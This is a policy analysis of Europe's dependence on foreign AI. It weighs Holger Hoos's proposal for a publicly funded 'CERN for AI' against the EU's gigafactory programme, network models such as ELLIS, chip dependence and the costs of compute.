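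The sums have since grown enormously in both Europe and the United States. According to Pal, European companies and investors pledged €150 billion in February 2025, and the EU's InvestAI initiative added €50 billion. The private American joint venture Stargate, announced the same year, came to $500 billion for AI infrastructure, according to the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. That is well over twice the European total. These figures are promises of total investment, not yearly spending, and little of the money is meant for university laboratories. They make it very plausible that European laboratories cannot match the companies' facilities, but they do not measure how badly governments underfund public research.

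Hoos and Irgens criticise how Europe spends its money as much as how little it spends. They blame "a lack of scale and focus". They say the Commission in effect hands its funds back to the member states through many modest, mostly unconnected projects, perhaps hoping that these will add up to something big. National programmes run alongside these projects with little coordination. Hoos had already told Mols (2021) that European countries are too small to compete with China and the US on their own.

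The Commission largely agreed, saying in 2020 that Europe "cannot afford to maintain the current fragmented landscape", in which no centre was big enough to compete with the world's leading institutes. *Wege zur Stärkung der Forschung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Europa* (Weber, Dachs and colleagues, 2026), a study for the German government's expert commission on research and innovation, explains how the waste could arise. Because the EU and its members both fund research, they may pay for the same thing twice or leave gaps, and a grant that suits one country may not be the best use of the money for Europe. The study presents these as risks of the system and does not estimate their cost.

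Spreading research funding widely has some merit, and Hoos has made part of the case for it. He told the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist’s opinion* (2019) that Luxembourg had excellent AI scientists and that small countries sometimes had an advantage because they could move faster. Many small grants are also a sensible way to fund research when nobody knows which idea will work, but they are a poor way to fund a very large computer, which would be useless if split among 27 countries. The complaint about fragmentation is therefore much stronger for compute than for research in general.

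### Canada as a model

Hoos told Scholl that Canada had become an AI superpower "with relatively modest investment". It deliberately put a large share of its money into universities and basic research rather than industry. Companies came anyway, he said, because basic research in AI is often very close to practical use. He wanted German policymakers to take note.

Four years earlier, in October 2018, Hoos had grouped Canada with the US and China as places where governments invested heavily and companies had much to offer, according to *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene* (Riksen, 2018). The two statements are compatible if Canada spent a lot for its size and little compared with the US, but he gave no amounts, so "modest" is hard to check. Canada also had some help from Europe's brain drain. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work in Toronto helped start the deep learning boom, was born and educated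 in Britain.

Canada did attract industry. Sander Wubben, a Dutch entrepreneur who spent part of 2018 in Toronto, told Innovation Origins that the city's universities were doing well and that many large companies had research labs there. Canada had more trouble keeping its own AI companies. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and the American software company ServiceNow bought Element AI, Montreal's best-known AI firm, in 2020. Cohere, a Toronto-founded developer of language models, is an important exception. Canada has also found it harder to keep researchers. It had strong net inflows of AI talent around 2020, but by 2025 it had a net outflow about three times Germany's on the AI Index measure (−7.1 against −2.4).

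Canada thus shows that a country can do first-rate science for fairly little money and still see American companies buy the results. Basic research alone would not give Europe sovereignty. It would also need, for example, investors willing to fund growth or a public institution that cannot be sold.

### What Aachen asked for and what it got

In September 2023 Hoos and Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist at the University of Bonn, hosted a meeting of Humboldt Professors for AI in Aachen. The professors unanimously approved seven recommendations to the German government, set out in the Humboldt Foundation's *Sieben Empfehlungen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI) an die Deutsche Bundesregierung* (2023):

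1. Fund a broad range of AI research, including related work in the social sciences and ethics.
2. Work towards technological independence, with national and EU spending to match investment in the US and China.
3. Build large computing and data centres specifically for AI, since expanding existing supercomputers would not be enough.
4. Keep funding the Humboldt Professorships for AI, and bring in a more diverse group of candidates, especially non-Germans.
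5. Pay for AI projects that the European Research Council (ERC) judges worthy of funding but cannot afford, if the money is spent in Germany.
6. Give a wider range of AI researchers a say in government strategy, through a body at a high level of government.
7. Use the Humboldt Professors as advisers.

Hoos hoped this advice would help Germany "to avoid slipping further behind China and the USA", according to FAU's *AI recommendations for the German government* (2023). The second recommendation is by far the most expensive, and the professors gave no figure for it. If "investment" includes what American companies spend, no European government could spend nearly as much. The fourth and seventh recommendations would benefit the professors themselves.

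The fifth is the most practical of the seven. European reviewers have already chosen the projects, so Germany could fund good research quickly and with little extra paperwork. It would also be one more national programme, which fits poorly with Hoos and Irgens's complaint a month later about uncoordinated national spending. But it would at least follow a European ranking of quality.

In March 2026, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia committed up to €180 million to a new computer science building at RWTH Aachen University, according to the university's *New building for computer science with an integrated AI center planned* (2026). The building will house the university's AI Center, which Hoos leads with Sebastian Trimpe, and should have room for about 400 staff and nearly 5,000 students. Hoos called it an essential step "on the path from coal to AI".

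More room for students addresses one part of the spiral Hoos described in 2018, if the university can find people to teach them. It does little about the salaries, data and computing capacity that companies use to attract researchers. The funding is a success for Hoos, but it is also regional and goes to a single campus, which makes it an example of the scattered investment he criticises.

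## Whether a public European research centre would reduce the dependence

Hoos's main proposal for reducing the dependence is a large public research centre, a "CERN for AI". His confederation has campaigned for one since 2018 without success, according to science-diplomacy.eu's *How to lobby for large international science projects*.

In 2020 Hoos told Times Higher Education that the centre would host up to 800 researchers but employ no permanent academics, only support staff. Leading scholars would receive large grants and in return spend part of their time there, without leaving their home countries for good. He hoped this would reassure governments that feared a central hub would undercut their own AI strategies. The centre would supplement a Europe-wide network of laboratories. In 2022 he described to Scholl a matching network of computers, with the largest at the hub and smaller ones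 in each country. In 2023 he told the Humboldt Foundation that the centre would cost about €10 billion and should be open to the whole world.

By January 2024 he went further, saying in Science Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024) that the EU should build its own AI model for companies to develop products on, because he doubted that Mistral or its German rival Aleph Alpha would ever have the resources to compete with the American giants. The model would be open source and multilingual, and would be trained on a smaller but better dataset. He put the cost at "small billions" of euros. Scientists would give up their other duties for a few years and work at a single site, since such a project needs people "who are 100% dedicated to this".

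That is hard to reconcile with the part-time visitors of 2020. Visitors can do excellent research and take it home, but a model that hospitals and ministries rely on needs staff who stay to maintain it. The 2024 version would therefore do more to reduce dependence, but it would be harder to staff. Hoos accepted that the EU could not match American salaries. He hoped that enough people "not solely motivated by money" would come, and noted that all his doctoral students could earn far more at a US technology company.

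### What the CERN model is meant to secure

In early 2026 Hoos and Irgens listed six features that CAIRNE considers key to CERN's success:

1. **A treaty between governments.** It gives CERN political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. **Independence from industry, single countries and bodies such as the Commission.** CERN takes only public money, so that private interests do not steer its decisions.
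3. **A scientist and a political delegate from each member country on the governing body.** This balances scientific ambition against political reality.
4. **Large, long-term funding, bound by the treaty.** Projects can continue for decades, whoever is in government.
5. **One physical site.** Talent, money and equipment in one place reach the critical mass that very hard technical problems need.
6. **Visiting scientists.** They take what they learn back to their own institutions and companies, so every member country benefits.

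The first and fourth features protect the centre from a change of government, but a treaty is slow. Seifert reports in *All sounds good except when you look* that CERN's founders took almost four and a half years from the first proposal, in December 1949, to full ratification. If governments started in early 2027 and moved at the same pace, they would finish in mid-2031 and could then begin to build. Such a delay matters more for AI than it did for CERN, because AI has changed enormously in less time than that, while the particles CERN studies stayed the same.

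Hoos's 2024 plan still allowed for a joint undertaking, a type of partnership the EU can create under its existing treaties. The 2026 article instead calls for a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to commit to a centre on the CERN model. A coalition would at least not have to wait for all 27 member states.

### A network without a hub

The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of research sites, prefers to have no central hub. In 2020 its board member Nuria Oliver cited the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), which has several sites across Europe, as a better model than CERN. ELLIS's scientific coordinator, Daniela Diaconu, argued that the term AI now covers too many different needs for any single organisation to meet.

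A network can also start with the laboratories Europe already has, and no government has to agree to a site in another country. EMBL's record is also impressive. Its bioinformatics institute spent decades curating the protein database on which Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, the Nobel Prize-winning system that predicts protein structures. The Lisbon Council (2026) cites this as proof of what European public research can do for AI, in a brief that grew out of events it held with Google DeepMind.

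Hoos replied that "sometimes you just have to get the right people together". His own plan includes a network, so the dispute is only about what a hub would add. A hub may not add much for most research, but it adds a great deal for training a large model, because someone has to assemble a big computer and a full-time team. The team and the computer could still be at different sites. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, recommended one hub for the people and one to five separate hubs for the machines.

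### The Commission's gigafactories

Von der Leyen said in February 2025 that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission has since used similar words for its AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, and for AI for Science, which Hoos and Irgens describe as largely a bundle of research grants.

Von der Leyen said in Dublin in November 2026 that seven gigafactories are planned for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, making it about four times as powerful as the largest data centres now running in the EU. Together they would more than double the EU's AI compute, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Bids were due by 12 November, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until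 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

Little of the money is certain. The Commission hopes for €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU and the participating countries promise to spend the remaining €10 billion on computing time once the machines work, rather than on construction. The operators use that promise to raise money. The EU can pay at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the countries must at least match its share. So far the EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

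Hoos and Irgens are right that the gigafactories are not a CERN. Most of the money is private, the sites are scattered, and the gigafactories rent out machines instead of bringing scientists together. But Hoos and Irgens do not discuss whether this would make Europe less dependent, which matters much more than the name.

The Commission has a good case on that question. The gigafactories already have a legal basis and a timetable, and European developers could use them years before a treaty organisation existed. If demand is lower than expected, private investors bear much of the loss. The centre might also need the gigafactories to run its models, because a computer big enough to train a good model could not also run it for a whole continent.

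They would do so only if they had spare capacity. Each operator must find customers for the capacity that public authorities do not buy, and the tender allows the big global cloud companies to be among the first customers. Open Future points out that the customers are likely to include the companies whose dominance the policy is supposed to reduce.

In 2024, the Commission's scientific advisers proposed an institute to help scientists use AI, which would be closer to a research centre. Critics said the plan was too narrow, too spread out and lacked a concrete budget, according to Science Business' *EU science advisers back call for a ‘CERN for AI’* (2024). Renda, of CEPS, has suggested combining that proposal with CLAIRE's in one large project.

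### A larger centre with products to sell

The Centre for Future Generations wants a bigger institution than Hoos does, with much closer ties to business. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The institution would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI in two ways. Some programme directors would fund outside laboratories for five to seven years, much as the American defence agency ARPA funded the forerunner of the internet. Others would lead in-house teams, which suit large models and work too sensitive to share.

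Reddel and Pataki estimate in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that competing with the leading companies by 2026 would have taken about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips". Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that €400 million buys and connects about 5,000 of these. At that price, 200,000 would cost around €16 billion, which is more than Hoos's whole budget.

This plan makes more provision than Hoos's for turning research into something people can use. The centre's staff would include engineers who match new AI capabilities with the needs of companies and public services. The plan would also use a joint undertaking to avoid the long wait for a treaty. But the centre would give up some of the independence that Hoos and Irgens value, because companies would help pay for it. Member countries would keep ultimate control, though the centre may find it hard to refuse partners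 whose money it needs.

### American chips

Eighteen members of the European Parliament have warned that the gigafactories could deepen Europe's dependence on American chips, in a market "dominated by a single supplier". That supplier, Nvidia, provides roughly 85% of Europe's AI processors, according to TNW's *GPUaaS is reinforcing the illusion of European AI sovereignty* (2026), which also reports the warning. France wants the gigafactories to test and scale up European technology instead of mainly adding to demand for Nvidia's, according to Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology*.

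The objection applies to Hoos's centre too. Any competitive computer today would run mostly on American-designed chips, and when he proposes the centre he does not discuss where its chips would come from. The centre would need fewer chips than seven gigafactories would, but no European company could supply them.

However, relying on foreign chips is less dangerous than relying on a foreign model. In June 2026 an order from the US government cut off access to Fable 5 within hours. Chips already installed in Europe would keep working after such an order. The US government could still block spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips, but the centre would fall behind over a few years, which would at least leave time to look for alternatives. Airbus accepts a similar risk, since American companies make or help to make the engines on many of its aircraft.

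The centre would also give governments more control than the gigafactories would. CLAIRE's *Statement on Future of AI in Europe* (2023), which Hoos and Irgens prepared, asked for publicly owned and operated infrastructure. A public owner can decide who uses the machines in an emergency, whereas a government that has bought a share of a gigafactory's computing time controls only that share.

### What €10 billion would buy

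The €10 billion Hoos proposes for the centre equals the public contribution planned for the gigafactories and a third of their total cost. The Commission estimates that one gigafactory needs at least €4–5 billion, so the centre could buy one machine of that size with about half its budget. Even at €500,000 each, 800 researchers would cost €400 million a year. The rest of the budget would cover the researchers and electricity for several years, but not new chips whenever the old ones became outdated.

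Hoos's budget looks small beside what US technology companies spend. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to the Reuters report on the Bank of England's warning. At the exchange rate used in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026), Hoos's budget is less than 4% of that. Bonds are only part of the companies' funding. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are spending about $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to TNW, which equals the cost of Hoos's centre roughly every six days.

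trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reported that von der Leyen thinks Europe needs €500 billion, partly for more compute and its own top models. But the American figures overstate the competition a research centre would face. Much of the American capacity serves paying customers, and some of it will have been wasted if the bubble Hoos warned of in 2025 bursts.

There is also good evidence that a model's capabilities depend on more than compute. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting results from the same machines, has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. A current Nvidia chip performs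 roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

So a single gigafactory-sized machine is big enough to train a model on that scale. This supports Hoos's view that a public project should look for better methods and data instead of copying the companies' spending. It also helps the ELLIS case, since good ideas can come from any laboratory.

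But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The final training run takes twelve days if the method is already known, but finding the method takes a great many experiments. A company with ten times the machines can try far more ideas. It can also keep the best ones secret, which is Hoos's objection to research behind closed doors, and the centre would have to rediscover them. The companies' own models now speed up their research, and a European centre would have to rent those models from America or make do with weaker ones.

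A centre on Hoos's budget could thus plausibly produce a good model, but it would probably not catch up with the leaders. Hoos was convinced in 2023 that Europe would soon catch up if it invested in AI as it had in Airbus. A good model would still help a lot in a cut-off, because Europe would need something to switch to, and it would not have to be the best in the world.

### CERN gives its results away and Airbus sells aircraft

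Hoos uses CERN as his model for organising the centre and Airbus as his proof that Europe can catch up. But CERN publishes its findings, while Airbus keeps its designs private and earns its money from customers it had to win from Boeing. Airbus, which European companies founded in 1970, did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003, whereas AI companies replace their models within months.

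Airbus is also a success chosen with hindsight. Science Business contrasted it with Quaero, a Franco-German attempt to build an alternative to Google Search, and Gaia-X, a long-delayed European data infrastructure. Hoos accepted that such experiences had made the Commission cautious, but replied that no technology giant would ever have got started with so much caution. That is a fair argument for taking the risk, but it does not address how to avoid another failure like Quaero.

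Hoos puts the centre somewhere between his two models. The CLAIRE statement refers to "pre-competitive development", in which the public pays for the shared groundwork and companies compete on the products. Its precedent is the sequencing of the human genome, which the company Celera set out to do for profit in the 1990s. A public project made sure that the knowledge was available to everyone, including industry. Hoos expected publicly developed language models to work in the same way and to have "great market value".

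If a public centre's work is available to everyone, it is also available to Google and Microsoft. Hoos and Irgens proudly note that the World Wide Web came from CERN. The companies that made the most money from it, however, are American. They write that Europe did not reap the benefits of its own nuclear physics either. More recently, a European public database helped a Google-owned company develop AlphaFold.

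American companies' access to a public European model would harm Europe commercially more than it would harm its sovereignty. If Europe can run and improve the model without anyone's consent, it can still do so when Google has a copy. But a large American company could combine the centre's best ideas with its own data and far greater compute and sell Europeans a better product, leaving Europe with a model to fall back on but no AI industry of its own.

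Petropoulos and colleagues would restrict access in stages. Their institution would at first publish its models, then license the more dangerous ones to approved firms, and finally keep the most dangerous on its own machines and charge for access. This would bring in money and limit misuse. Misuse is a serious problem for Hoos's plan because nobody can recall a published model if terrorists find a use for it. But the restrictions would also prevent outsiders from freely inspecting the most capable systems, and allowing such inspection is one of Hoos's reasons for wanting public AI.

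Hoos answers that the centre would be "a nucleus for a European AI economy", surrounded by smaller and larger firms that draw on its talent. This argument has some force, because researchers' expertise is harder to copy than their papers. A nearby start-up can hire someone who helped build the model, and visitors can found companies across Europe when they return home. But Google can hire the same people, and American companies can buy the start-ups, as they did in Canada.

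A European AI economy would also need investors and, above all, customers. In the gigafactory programme, a public promise to buy computing time helps operators to borrow. Governments could similarly promise to buy services from European firms that build on the centre's models. Hoos's proposals for the centre do not include such a promise, and without one the centre's best customers may well be the companies he wants Europe to depend on less.
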